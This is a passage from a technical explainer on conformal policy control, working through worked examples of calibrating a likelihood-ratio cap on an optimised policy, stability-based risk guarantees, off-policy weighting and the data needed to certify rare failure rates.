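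A tolerance as strict as 0.02 triggers the fallback. The safe policy's recorded risk is exactly 0.02, but the allowance raises the estimate to 21/1,001, or about 0.021, so even the first value fails.

These results assume a fine grid. A grid made only of the observed likelihood ratios would have three values, 0.11, 3.33 and 60, because there are three actions. With α = 0.05, 0.11 would pass and 3.33 would fail, so the search would return 0.11, leaving the operator with the safe policy. With α = 0.10, it would return 3.33 instead of 4.7, and C would make up 8 per cent of actions instead of nearly 11. Both limits are more cautious than necessary. Adding values between the observed ratios takes little computation, since the necessary probabilities are already available. The problem mostly affects systems with few possible actions.

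### When the risk rises and then falls

The corrected risk goes up at every step in the table above, but it doesn't have to. In another example with the same two policies and 1,000 records, A still fails 1 per cent of the time, B now fails 30 per cent of the time (27 violations in 90 records), C never fails, and the tolerance is now 0.15.

| β | Corrected risk |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 0.144 |
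| 1.09 | 0.150 |
| 3.33 | 0.216 |
| 20 | 0.179 |
| 48 | 0.150 |
| 60 | 0.142 |

As β increases to 3.33, the constrained policy replaces A with B and the risk rises. Beyond 3.33 the cap no longer affects B, and further increases replace both A and B with the harmless C, so the risk falls. The search stops at about 1.09 and never reaches the values above 48, all of which would pass. This looks perverse because the policy at 1.09 has an estimated risk of 0.146 from the records alone, while the optimised policy, which the search never reached, has 0.091.

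Standard conformal risk control searches in the other direction, starting from the most aggressive setting, and stops at the first one that passes. Here it would start at β = 60, where the corrected risk is 0.142, and deploy the optimised policy at once, which is the better choice if C really never fails.

However, only ten records support the estimate that C never fails. If C's true failure rate were 20 per cent, ten records would still show no failures about one time in nine. The downward search would then have deployed the optimised policy at a true risk of 0.211, far above the tolerance of 0.15. The upward search would have stopped at 1.09, where C makes up only 5 per cent of actions and the true risk would be 0.156, slightly over the tolerance. A low estimate at the far end of the grid usually depends on a few heavily weighted records, and the optimiser's curse is strongest there. Prinster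 and colleagues therefore require every smaller β on the grid to pass as well, and their proof relies on this condition.

The rule is equivalent to replacing the estimated risk curve with its running maximum and taking the last β at which that maximum is at most α. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) chooses a score threshold for a language model's output in a similar way, but takes the running maximum separately for each calibration case. For losses that depend directly on a setting, Prinster and colleagues argue that the case-by-case version is far more cautious. Different cases reach their worst values at different settings, and this version adds those values together as if they occurred at the same setting.

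"Every smaller β" means every smaller β on the grid, so a coarse grid can miss a breach. In this example, every value on a grid of 0.11, 1, 50 and 60 would pass, with corrected risks of 0.037, 0.144, 0.148 and 0.142, so the algorithm would remove the cap. A coarse grid made the earlier answers too cautious, but here it would defeat the purpose of searching upwards.

### Later rounds

After the first deployment, the operator has new records from the constrained policy and can train a better policy and calibrate again. The records now come from several policies, and they are linked because the results of the first round influenced which policy ran in the second. This situation is called feedback covariate shift.

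The exact weights for this case come from an earlier paper, *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024). The method pools all the past records with a hypothetical next case and ignores the order in which they arrived. A record's weight is the probability that it arrived last, given the policies in use at each step. To find it, the computer would have to list every possible ordering and, for each one, multiply the probabilities that the successive policies give to the actions in that order. The weight is the sum of these products over the orderings that end with this record, divided by the sum over all orderings.

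In *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, Barber and Tibshirani (2025) present ordinary conformal prediction as the special case in which all orderings are equally probable. They also note that the calculation needs only the relative probabilities of different orderings. The unknown relation between actions and outcomes is the same in every ordering, so it cancels, leaving terms that depend on the policies, which the operator knows.

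The calculation is impractical because there are too many orderings. Ten items have 3.6 million orderings, and 1,000 records plus one future case have about 10²⁵⁷⁰. If earlier policies depended on earlier records, the computer would also have to work out which policy would have run in each round under each ordering.

Prinster and colleagues replace the past policies with a single mixture, which combines them in proportion to the number of calibration records each produced. If the safe policy produced 600 records and the first constrained policy produced 400, the mixture probability of an action is 0.6 times its probability under the safe policy plus 0.4 times its probability under the constrained one. Each record's weight then takes one division: the candidate policy's probability for the recorded action divided by the mixture's. This method treats every past record as an independent draw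 from the mixture, which ignores both the order of the rounds and the influence of earlier results on later policies.

The exact weights and the mixture weights can differ, as a case small enough to calculate in full shows for the protein model with cautious and bold edits. The safe policy, which had a 10 per cent probability of making a bold edit, chose a cautious one in round one. A second policy, with a 50 per cent probability of each, chose a bold edit in round two. The candidate for round three makes bold edits 70 per cent of the time, and the hypothetical next action is a bold edit. Of the six orderings of these three items, the two that end with the cautious edit each have a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.015, and the four that end with a bold edit have a total probability of 0.70. The exact weight of the cautious record is therefore 0.03/0.73, or 0.04. The mixture gives it 0.08,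 twice as much. If the cautious edit succeeded and the bold one failed, the mixture makes the candidate look safer than it should.

The example has only two records, far fewer than anyone would use, so it is a poor guide to the size of the error with hundreds, and no theorem covers that case either. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, a follow-up paper by Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), states that the guarantee of conformal policy control applies only to exact weights, and that the original work did not establish how the mixture weights relate to the exact ones.

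Guo and colleagues propose a different approximation. They build a table of the probability that each round's policy gives to each item's action, with a row for each policy and a column for each item. They then rescale the rows and columns in turn until each row and each column adds up to 1 (the Sinkhorn algorithm). The last row gives the weights. Unlike the mixture, this method enforces the constraint that each item came from exactly one round and each round produced one item. Guo and colleagues report that the approximation error was small in their tests. In the three-item example above, however, the method gives the cautious record a weight of 0.10, which is further from the exact value of 0.04 than the mixture's 0.08, so any advantage over the mixture would have to come from larger sets of records.

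The paper also proves that if a single fixed policy produced all the past records, the exact weights reduce to ordinary importance weights divided by their total. In the first round, the mixture contains only the safe policy and gives these same weights, so the approximation introduces no error.

In later rounds, the cap can apply to the ratio between the new policy and either the original safe policy or the last constrained one. With the second choice the caps multiply, so a β of 2 in each of five rounds could make an action 32 times as probable as it was at the start, or more after rescaling. The records then have to support each step, because there is no fixed limit on how far the policy can move from the original.

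### Other gaps between the algorithm and the theorem

The theorem uses the highest test-point weight that any possible action could have. The algorithm uses the highest weight among the actions it has sampled, which can fall below the true maximum but never exceed it. If the sample misses an action with an extremely high weight, the algorithm reserves too little weight for the unseen case and may return too large a β.

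An operator can avoid this by using an upper bound on the weights, though this can be more cautious than necessary. In the first round, the cap ensures that no weight exceeds β/ψ(β), so the operator can use that value without searching for a maximum. In the three-action example, it equals the true maximum for every β from 0.11 to 60. In later rounds, if the reference policy in the cap produced a share s of the calibration records, no weight can exceed β/(s × ψ(β)). With s = 0.1, this bound is ten times as high as in the first round, and it may be much higher than any weight that occurs.

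The estimate of the normaliser ψ(β) contains sampling error, but this doesn't affect the choice of β in the first round. The same ψ(β) divides every record's weight and w_max, so it cancels in the corrected risk. In later rounds, the mixture includes the constrained policies from earlier rounds, each with its own estimated normaliser. These normalisers do not cancel, and an error in one of them changes some records' weights more than others.

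The correct normaliser depends on the context, because the two policies may nearly agree in one context and differ greatly in another. The pseudocode, however, estimates a single normaliser ψ for each β. This is harmless when there is only one context, as in the three-action example, but with several contexts the search can choose a β whose risk exceeds the tolerance.

Suppose half of all cases are easy, where both policies behave identically and never fail, and the other half follow the three-action example with its original failure rates. The operator has 1,000 records of each kind and a tolerance of 0.05. Assume also that the recorded failure rates are the true ones. With a separate normaliser for each context, the search returns a β of about 4.6, and the constrained policy's risk is 0.045. With a single normaliser, β is about 15.9 and the risk is 0.056, which is above the tolerance.

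The error arises because the sampler rejects many proposals in hard contexts and almost none in easy ones. It keeps drawing until it accepts an action, so every hard context still ends in an action, but the single normaliser gives these contexts less weight, as if some had been dropped. A single normaliser would be correct if the sampler drew a new context after every rejection, but a medical chatbot that worked this way would leave many of the harder questions unanswered. Estimating ψ separately for each recorded context removes the error but requires a batch of draws for each one.

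The proof assumes a fixed set of possible β values, but the algorithm builds its grid of values from the observed ratios, so exchanging one record for another can change which values are available. The grid also ends at the largest ratio in the sample. If every value passes, the algorithm removes the cap, even for unseen actions with higher ratios. An operator could deal with both problems by choosing a fine grid in advance and keeping its highest value as the cap when every value passes.

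## What is guaranteed, and why the proof needs stability

Prinster and colleagues prove a bound slightly above the declared tolerance. Under the constrained policy, the expected loss of the next action is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε measures how far the chosen limit, β̂, moves when one case takes another's place in the calibration data. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069. A laboratory that declared a tolerance of 5 per cent would have a guarantee of 6.9 per cent.

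### Replace-one stability and the other assumptions

If the next case had traded places with one of the calibration records, the algorithm would have chosen a slightly different limit, β. The relative change is the larger limit divided by the smaller, minus 1, so limits of 2.00 and 2.04 give 0.02. Its average over random draws of the data must be at most ε. Prinster and colleagues call this property relative replace-one stability. They use a ratio because β multiplies probabilities, so a rise of 0.1 can change a policy noticeably when β is 0.5 but hardly matters when β is 50.

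Once ε reaches 1, the bound is at least B. No loss can exceed B anyway, so the theorem then guarantees nothing.

The theorem also needs the following:

- The safe policy's true risk is at most α.
- Every loss lies between 0 and B.
- All the policies give positive probability to the same actions, and no likelihood ratio falls below some positive β_min.
- The optimised policy's training did not use the calibration records, and the choice of β̂ does not depend on their order.
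- Contexts keep coming from the same distribution, and the relation between actions and losses does not change.
- The weights are exact, including the highest weight the next action could have.
- The operator fixes the available values of β in advance, and at least one of them passes (otherwise the safe policy stays in use).

An operator can meet some of these conditions by design, for instance by keeping the calibration data separate and mixing a little of the safe policy into the optimised one. The safe policy's true risk and whether the environment stays constant are empirical questions.

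### Why a cautious choice is not enough

The proof begins by putting the records and the next case into one unordered collection. Someone who saw this collection would know every action and loss, but not which case came last. For a given β, the exact weight of a case is the probability that it came last.

The proof next introduces an oracle, a hypothetical rule that uses the whole collection, including the next loss. It picks β*, the largest β for which the weighted average loss is at most α at that β and at every smaller one. Since β* depends only on the collection, it is the same whichever case came last. The expected loss at β* is therefore the weighted average, which is at most α. The same is true of any smaller β that depends only on the collection.

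The real algorithm's allowance for the unseen case can only raise the estimated risk, so its search never goes further than the oracle's, and β̂ ≤ β*.

In ordinary conformal risk control, the matching inequality completes the proof, because a more cautious setting never increases the next case's loss. Here the inequality is not enough to complete the proof, because the real β̂ is not one fixed value for the whole collection. It depends on which case is missing from the records.

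The earlier three-action example shows the effect. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a collection of the 1,000 records plus one more A without a violation, the oracle's limit is 0.668.

| Case that came last | Limit chosen from the other 1,000 | Probability of coming last |
|---|---|---|
| A without a violation | 0.576 | 62.7% |
| A with a violation | 0.592 | 0.6% |
| B or C without a violation | 0.572 | 32.3% |
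| B or C with a violation | 0.668 | 4.4% |

No limit exceeds the oracle's, but the two rows with violations add up to 0.0502 before rounding, slightly over the tolerance. When a violating B or C comes last, the records contain one fewer violation, so the algorithm allows a larger β, which makes B and C more probable. With β fixed at 0.576, the same collection would have a risk of only 0.0465.

The rest of the proof bounds this effect. It takes as a reference one of the possible limits at which the weighted average is at most α, then compares each case's weight at the real limit with its weight at the reference. Extra weight on a case matters in proportion to the distance between its loss and α, because a case with a loss of exactly α would leave an average of α unchanged. That distance is at most α for a harmless case and B − α for the worst one, which explains the factor max(α, B − α). Because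 the weights must add up to 1, overstating a harmless case's weight would lower the estimated risk, so the proof cannot just overstate every weight.

With 0.576 as the reference, the average relative change is 0.009, so the bound for this collection is 0.059. The actual risk is 0.0502, so the bound is far from tight. With a tolerance of 0.10, the limit is about 4.7 and depends much more on the ten C records. Removing one violating C record raises the limit to 9.0. The average relative change is then 0.081 and the bound is 0.17, although the actual risk is 0.1025. These figures describe a single collection, but the theorem averages over all the collections that could have arisen.

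### A counterexample and a more general rule

Stability matters more than the small excess in this example might suggest. Prinster and colleagues show this with a case in which the loss depends directly on a setting λ. There are two records and one next case, and all orders of the three are equally likely. The maximum loss is B = 1.5α, so B = 0.3 when α = 0.2. The losses are as follows.

| | λ₁ (boldest) | λ₂ | λ₃ | λ_max (safest) |
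|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 3 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 |

Every column averages at most 0.2, so any setting fixed in advance would meet the tolerance. The rule starts at the safest setting and moves towards bolder ones as long as the sum of the two recorded losses and 0.3, divided by three, is at most 0.2. This means the two losses can total at most 0.3.

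If case 1 comes last, the records are cases 2 and 3. Their losses add up to 0.3 at λ₃, λ₂ and λ₁, so the rule goes to λ₁, where case 1 has a loss of 0.3. If case 2 comes last, the other two losses add up to 0.45 at λ₁, so the rule stops at λ₂, where case 2 has a loss of 0.3. If case 3 comes last, the rule stops at λ₃, where case 3 has a loss of 0.3. The expected loss is therefore 0.3, or 1.5α, which is the highest possible value. Each choice is at least as cautious as the oracle's, which would be λ₁, but leaving a case out always leads the rule to the setting where that case has its highest loss.

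The rule in this example is generalised conformal risk control, which Prinster and colleagues designed for losses that can rise as well as fall. For instance, a medical chatbot might discard claims below a confidence threshold, with the loss being the share of the remaining claims that are false. If four claims remain and one is false, the share is 25 per cent. If a higher threshold then removes one of the true claims, the share rises to 33 per cent.

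For losses that only fall as λ grows, the rule gives the same answer as ordinary conformal risk control. For other losses, the expected loss is at most α + Kε, where K is the fastest rate at which any loss can change with λ, and ε is the average absolute change in the chosen λ when one case replaces another. The theorem assumes that cases are exchangeable and that every individual loss at the safest setting is at most α, whereas conformal policy control needs the loss at that setting to be at most α only on average. In the counterexample, neighbouring settings can differ in loss by the full 0.3, and replacing one case can move the choice by two settings. If the settings are one unit apart, the bound is 0.5, which is above the maximum loss and therefore useless.

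A user who knows K can compensate by calibrating at a stricter level. For each record, the procedure substitutes a loss of 0 at every setting, then a loss of B at every setting, and notes how far λ̂ moves. No real replacement would move λ̂ further. The user then lowers α until the stricter level plus K times the average movement is no greater than the original tolerance. Prinster and colleagues do not separately prove that the adjusted procedure meets the tolerance. Their main theorem does not directly establish this, because the stricter level depends on the same records.

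### How the cap makes the policy change smoothly

In policy control, the losses stay the same and β changes the weights. The proof therefore needs each action's probability to change smoothly with β. For the capped policy, Prinster and colleagues prove this from the definition alone. Their lemma is

|log π_β′(a | x) − log π_β(a | x)| ≤ |log β′ − log β|.

Multiplying β by c changes the probability of any action by at most a factor of c, up or down. Mathematicians call a function with this property 1-log-Lipschitz.

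To see why, suppose β is multiplied by c, where c is greater than 1. An action that stays uncapped keeps its numerator, and an action that stays capped has its numerator multiplied by c. If an action stops being capped, its numerator grows by a factor between 1 and c. The normaliser ψ(β) therefore grows by a factor between 1 and c. Each action's probability is its numerator divided by ψ(β), so it changes by a factor between 1/c and c. In the three-action example, raising β from 3.33 to 60, a factor of 18, raises the probability of C from 0.077 to 0.6, a factor of 7.8. Prinster and colleagues also show that no smaller constant would work in general. When nearly all the probability is in capped actions, ψ(β) grows almost in proportion to β, and an uncapped action's probability shrinks by almost the same factor.

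The lemma involves only the two policies, so the operator need not assume anything about how actions lead to failures. Other settings need their own smoothness assumption. If a policy's log-probabilities can change up to K times as fast as the logarithm of the setting, the theorem raises the ratio of the two limits to the power K before subtracting 1. With K = 3, a 2 per cent change in the setting counts as 1.02³ − 1, or 6.1 per cent. The theorem does not cover a setting that switches abruptly from one trained model to another, because such a setting has no finite K.

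In an earlier preprint of the paper, the theorem measured ε by the absolute change in β̂ and assumed that each unnormalised weight changes with β at a rate of at most K, which gave a bound of α + BKε. A variant used K′, the rate of change of (ℓᵢ − α) × wᵢ, and gave α + K′ε. These rates depend on the scale of the weights. Multiplying all the unnormalised weights by ten leaves every policy and risk estimate unchanged but makes K ten times as large. The later version uses ratios, which do not depend on scale, and the lemma removes the need to know K when β is a likelihood-ratio bound.

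### When the limit jumps

The limit can be unstable even when the policy is smooth. In the earlier example, where B often fails and C never does, the corrected risk peaks at 0.216 and then falls. With a tolerance of 0.217, every β passes, so the algorithm deploys the optimised policy, which chooses C 60 per cent of the time. If just one of the 63 harmless B records had been a failure, the peak would have been 0.224, and the search would have stopped at a β of 2.9, where the policy chooses C 7 per cent of the time.

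The two limits, 60 and 2.9, differ by a factor of about 20. If exchanges with an effect this large had a probability of one in twenty, they alone would bring ε to about 1 and make the guarantee empty. The risk curve therefore has to cross α clearly, with no near miss at a smaller β.

An operator cannot calculate ε exactly in practice, because it is an average over datasets the operator has not seen and includes the next loss. The theorem also gives no formula for how ε shrinks as records accumulate. The operator can check for instability by removing or exchanging records and repeating the calibration, which takes only computing time. This would reveal a jump like the one above, but the resulting estimate of ε would have no guarantee.

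*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* measures stability in the loss. For each case in the collection, it takes the loss at the setting chosen without that case and subtracts the loss at a reference setting chosen using all the cases. Let s be an upper bound on the average difference. If the reference rule has an expected loss of at most α − s, the rule actually used has an expected loss of at most α. For losses that only fall, s is zero, which is why ordinary conformal risk control has no excess. A large move in the setting adds little to the average difference if it barely affects the loss, whereas a bound based on ε has to allow for the largest increase in loss that such a move could cause. The theorem covers only exchangeable data, and the paper leaves the extension to weighted data for later work.

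The paper also derives rates at which the excess shrinks. If the cases are independent and the safest setting has zero loss, the excess is of order 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, for any bounded loss and a grid of evenly spaced settings. With 1,000 records and 101 settings, the formula gives an excess of up to 0.075, which is large compared with a tolerance of 0.1. With 100,000 records, this limit drops to 0.008. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) finds an excess of order √(log m / n) for a grid of m settings. At that rate, going from 100 settings to 10,000 raises the excess by about 40 per cent. Halving the excess takes four times as many records.

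The bound on the excess is much smaller when the losses are smooth and their average clearly crosses α. If the average loss crosses α with slope at least m and stays away from α elsewhere, and no individual loss changes faster than L, the excess is at most L/(m(n + 1)). With L = 2, m = 0.5 and n = 1,000 records, this bound is about 0.004.

In practice, *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* estimates s by the bootstrap, drawing artificial datasets with replacement from the calibration data, computing the average increase in each, and averaging the results. The user then calibrates at α minus this estimate. In a test with 1,000 photographs, where a classifier could decline to answer, the estimate was 0.006, and the correction raised accuracy on the answered photographs from just below the 90 per cent target to just above it. In a test with 500 polyp images, where the loss was the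 share of marked pixels that were not polyp, the estimate was 0.00007 and the correction made almost no difference. These results suggest that the excess can be very small for ordinary problems, although the paper does not prove that the bootstrap estimate is valid.

### Whether the excess accumulates

In the proof, the excess does not accumulate when a laboratory retrains and recalibrates over several rounds. Each round's weighted risk estimate is compared with the original α, so the bound for that round contains only that round's ε.

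The proof is written as an induction that starts from the safe policy and assumes at each step that the previous round's risk was at most α. The theorem proves only a weaker bound for earlier rounds, α plus an excess. But the calculation for the current round never uses the assumption, so the excesses do not accumulate across rounds.

An excess can persist if the operator measures the cap from the last constrained policy instead of the original safe one, because a failed calibration then returns the operator to that policy, whose risk may already be above α. The expected number of failures also grows with use, whatever the rate. Five rounds of 100 proposals allow an average of 34.5 failures at a rate of 0.069, compared with 25 at 0.05.

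### Guarantees on average and with high probability

Even with ε equal to zero, the guarantee is an average over calibration datasets, and a laboratory usually has only one. The expected risk is 0.05 if, for example, 19 datasets in 20 lead to a policy with a risk of 0.03 and the twentieth leads to one with a risk of 0.43. An expected risk of 0.05 still means that at most half of all datasets can lead to a risk of 0.10 or more, and at most a tenth to a risk of 0.50 or more.

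Other methods guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, the deployed policy's true risk is at most α. They put no limit on the risk in the remaining cases. With α = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and B = 1, the expected loss could be as high as 0.145. So neither kind of guarantee implies the other.

High-probability guarantees usually require stronger evidence. Suppose a laboratory has a tolerance of 0.05 and 1,000 records from the policy it wants to assess, so the records need no weighting.

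| Rule | Failures allowed in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Conformal rule, guarantee on average | 49 |
| Exact binomial test, 95% confidence | 38 |
| Exact binomial test, 95% confidence across 100 candidates | 28 |
| Hoeffding's inequality, 95% confidence | 11 |

The third row divides the 5 per cent chance of error equally among the candidates. Hoeffding's inequality works for any bounded loss, not just failures and successes, so it is stricter. Importance weights further increase the number of records needed. If a single record can have a weight of 10, the Hoeffding margin becomes ten times as wide, and about 60,000 records would be needed even if none were failures. Sharper inequalities need fewer records, but large weights still increase the number.

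Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh applied such inequalities to reinforcement learning in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). Their method uses records from earlier policies to bound a new policy's performance at a chosen confidence level. This protects the user from replacing a working policy with a worse one because of a lucky estimate, but the user may need more data before adopting a better policy.

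Seldonian algorithms, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019, extend the idea to constraints on behaviour in general. A user might require that the probability of causing harm be at most 5 per cent. The algorithm returns a solution only if the data show with enough confidence that it meets the requirement. Later versions cover fairness constraints and changes in the population. A Seldonian algorithm certifies the solution it produces but cannot make another developer's existing model safer. Conformal policy control can do this by rejecting some of the model's proposals.

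Learn Then Test, which Angelopoulos and colleagues developed for losses that can rise and fall, tests for each setting the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α. The user may choose any setting for which the test rejects that hypothesis, after a correction for the number of tests. The correction guards against the optimiser's curse but makes the method more cautious. Learn Then Test, run with δ = 0.1, was more conservative than conformal risk control in every experiment in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* that compared the two. In the photograph experiment, it left more questions unanswered than the accuracy target required.

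Fannjiang and Park (2025) use multiple testing to choose among generative models for tasks such as protein design, where the system creates candidates instead of picking them from a list. Their guarantee protects the user from selecting a model that only appeared to meet the requirement, but trying more models requires stronger evidence for each. When the exact probabilities are unavailable, they have to estimate density ratios, and errors in those estimates can invalidate the guarantee.

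Prinster and colleagues argue that an average is the natural guarantee for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population. This is convincing for the contexts, because a deployed system encounters many of them and its failures average out. It is less convincing for the calibration data, because all users share the same β̂ and an unlucky dataset raises the risk for all of them at once. A company that calibrates hundreds of separate systems can reasonably care about the average, while a hospital that calibrates one has more reason to accept the tradeoffs of a high-probability guarantee.

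## Data coverage: what the safe policy's records can and cannot support

Data coverage is the extent to which the calibration records contain the contexts the new policy will meet and the actions it will take. (A prediction set's coverage is the chance that the set contains the true value, which is a different quantity.) The records describe some actions far better than others. In the three-action example, the operator has 900 records of A but only ten of C, the action the optimised policy prefers. An action that the safe policy never takes has no records, and one that it rarely takes may have too few to show how often it fails.

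### Actions that one policy never takes

The theorem requires the policies to be mutually absolutely continuous, meaning that each must give some probability to every action the other may take in the same context.

An action that the safe policy never takes has zero probability under any β, even if it is a good one. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, consider the same restriction for recommendation systems. They point out that it can exclude the best action even if the log holds many similar actions in similar contexts.

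Reweighting without such a restriction can be much worse. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy averages −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. Suppose the bad policy takes unlogged actions 60 per cent of the time and each of them earns −1. The log has no data on those actions, so the estimate counts them as 0, the best possible reward. The bad policy's estimate is therefore also −0.1, and a learner may choose that policy no matter how much data the learner has. The cap prevents this error by keeping the constrained policy away from unlogged actions.

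Such gaps are common. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) lists several causes, including continuous actions, which no log can cover completely, and treatments that nobody tried because of cost or ethics. One way to fill a gap is to assume smoothness, meaning that similar actions have similar outcomes. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) does this to bound a policy's value when the log lacks some of the policy's actions. Conformal policy control makes no such assumption, so it cannot use records of similar proteins to learn about an unlogged one.

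Top-p sampling can leave gaps in a language model's coverage that the model's own probabilities don't show. The model normally gives every token some probability, but top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, until their probabilities add up to p, and drops the rest. *Stale but Stable* (2026) warns that this breaks absolute continuity when the other policy is not truncated, because that policy can still choose the dropped tokens.

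Suppose the safe policy in the three-action example had run with p = 0.95. It would never have taken C, although the model's output would still give C a probability of 0.01. If the operator calibrated with that 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.10, β̂ would be about 10.5, and the constrained policy would choose C 21 per cent of the time despite having no records of it. *Stale but Stable* describes two remedies, both developed for training. One applies the same truncation to the new model. The other switches truncation off during data collection, and only this one would produce records of C.

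The opposite gap arises when the new policy has dropped an action that the safe policy takes. Suppose training eliminated A and left B and C with probabilities of one third and two thirds. Even at the lowest β, the constrained policy would choose only B or C, in the safe policy's ratio of nine to one. Its risk would be 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.11, more than five times the safe policy's 0.02. The algorithm would fall back on this policy whenever calibration failed.

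Mixing a little of the safe policy into the optimised one fixes this, as Prinster and colleagues suggest. With a 1 per cent mix, A has a probability of 0.009 under the new policy and a likelihood ratio of 0.01. At β = 0.01, the three capped probabilities are 0.009, 0.0009 and 0.0001, and rescaling them gives back the safe policy exactly. The drawback is that 1 per cent of the mixed policy's choices come from the safe policy instead of the optimised one.

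For long outputs, the two models should be mixed once per output, with the safe model writing the whole sequence 1 per cent of the time. Mixing their probabilities at every token would guarantee only that each token's ratio is at least 0.01. The ratio for a 32-token sequence could then be as low as 10⁻⁶⁴, and the search would have to start there to be sure of including the safe policy.

The prediction intervals of Taufiq and colleagues need absolute continuity in only one direction, meaning that any outcome possible under the new policy must also be possible under the old one. The new policy may rule out outcomes that the old one allowed, because their method never has to return to the old policy.

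### How far a given number of records can reach

A positive probability is a weak requirement. A uniformly random policy over proteins of 100 amino acids gives every sequence a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰, so no log would contain the sequences a trained model prefers. In practice, the number of records limits how far the new policy can depart from the safe one. Prinster and colleagues do not state the following relation, but it follows from rearranging their stopping rule.

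Let M be the largest weight at a given β, which in the first round is at most β/ψ(β). Let R be the weighted risk in the records alone. The weights of n records average about 1, so they add up to about n. That value of β passes if

(nR + MB) / (n + M) ≤ α,

and solving for M gives

M ≤ n(α − R) / (B − α).

M is the largest factor by which a new policy may multiply the safe policy's probability of any action. With 1,000 records, B = 1 and α = 0.05, M can be about 53 if the records show no violations, but only about 21 if the weighted risk is 0.03. Riskier policies can therefore depart less from the safe policy, because they use up more of the tolerance and what remains has to cover the unseen action.

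The safe policy has M = 1, so it too needs a minimum number of records to pass. In the table, a clean record is one with no loss, and B = 1.

| Tolerance α | Clean records for the safe policy to pass | Clean records for M = 10 | Largest M with 1,000 clean records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4 | 40 | 250 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 90 | 111 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 190 | 53 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 990 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 9,999 | 99,990 | the safe policy fails |

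With a small calibration set, the new policy can depart very little from the safe one. In one experiment, Prinster and colleagues began with 48 records, used a fifth of them for calibration and set the tolerance at 0.2. With about ten calibration records and no violations, M could start at about 2.5.

The relation also limits how often the constrained policy can take rare actions. If the safe policy takes an action with probability p, a log of n records contains it np times on average, and the constrained policy can take it with probability at most Mp. At α = 0.05, an action with an expected count of one in the log can therefore make up at most about 5 per cent of the constrained policy's choices, whatever the size of the log. For an action to make up half of those choices, its expected count must be at least nine or ten, or at least 24 if the weighted risk is 0.03.

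For long sequences, reweighting without a cap would require an enormous number of records. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that accurate reweighting takes roughly e^D records, where D is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old. The result holds when the logarithm of the likelihood ratio stays close to its average, as it often does in large systems. If that logarithm averages 0.2 per token, sequences of 32 tokens need about 600 records, and sequences of 100 tokens need about 485 million.

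When a log is too small, the problem may not be visible in its records. Chatterjee and Diaconis construct a case in which the reweighted estimate is almost always exactly 1, although the true value may be close to 0. This can happen because sequences that are at least a million times as probable under the new model as under the old one have a total probability of at most one in a million under the old one. A log of 1,000 records therefore has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing any of them. If those sequences are the ones that fail, and the new model produces little else, the log will probably show no failures.

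The allowance for the unseen action guards against this, because a weight of a million would push the corrected risk close to B. The cap keeps the KL divergence D at or below the logarithm of M, so e^D is at most M. At α = 0.05 and B = 1, a value of β passes only if the log has at least 19 times M records. The log is therefore large compared with what Chatterjee and Diaconis require for the constrained policy, if the algorithm has found the true largest weight.

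### Rare catastrophes

With a tolerance of 0.0001, the safe policy needs 9,999 clean records to pass, and one recorded failure raises the number to 19,999. These records only justify continuing to use the safe policy unchanged. Making some action ten times as probable would require almost 100,000 clean records.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, treats setting the acceptable failure rate as a normative decision and compares that rate with aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Even for the safe policy, supporting a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ per action would require about a billion clean records.

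Passing is also weak evidence about any one policy. A policy whose true failure rate is 0.0003, three times the tolerance, has a 5 per cent chance of producing 9,999 clean records. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test without failures should shift belief from a given harm rate towards half that rate. For a rate of 1 in 100, 138 clean prompts shift the odds by a factor of two. For rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts cannot shift the odds that far.

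Putting catastrophes on the same loss scale as ordinary violations either fails to limit catastrophes separately or leads to the same shortage of data. If every violation has a loss of 1 and the tolerance is 0.05, the guarantee permits all the violations to be catastrophes. If an ordinary violation has a loss of 1 and a catastrophe has a loss of 10,000, then B is 10,000 and the safe policy needs almost 200,000 clean records to pass at the same tolerance.

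Kaur sees more sensitive scoring as the main way to make a rare harm testable, since a judge that flags borderline outputs counts a more frequent event. For policy control, this could mean calibrating on near misses. If every catastrophe also counts as a near miss, keeping the rate of near misses at or below α does the same for catastrophes, but guarantees nothing lower. A much lower limit on catastrophes would need evidence that they make up only a small share of near misses.

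Skilled testers can also provoke failures deliberately, which is far more efficient. In Kaur's illustration, an attack succeeds on 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. One failed attempt then gives about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts in an ordinary benchmark for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. Such results can be a good reason to reject a policy, but they cannot be added to the calibration data because the testers' prompts do not follow the distribution of contexts in ordinary use.

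### A log that looks safe by luck

A small number of records can also be misleading at ordinary tolerances. In the three-action example, C violates the constraint 20 per cent of the time, so there is about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) that its ten records show no violations.

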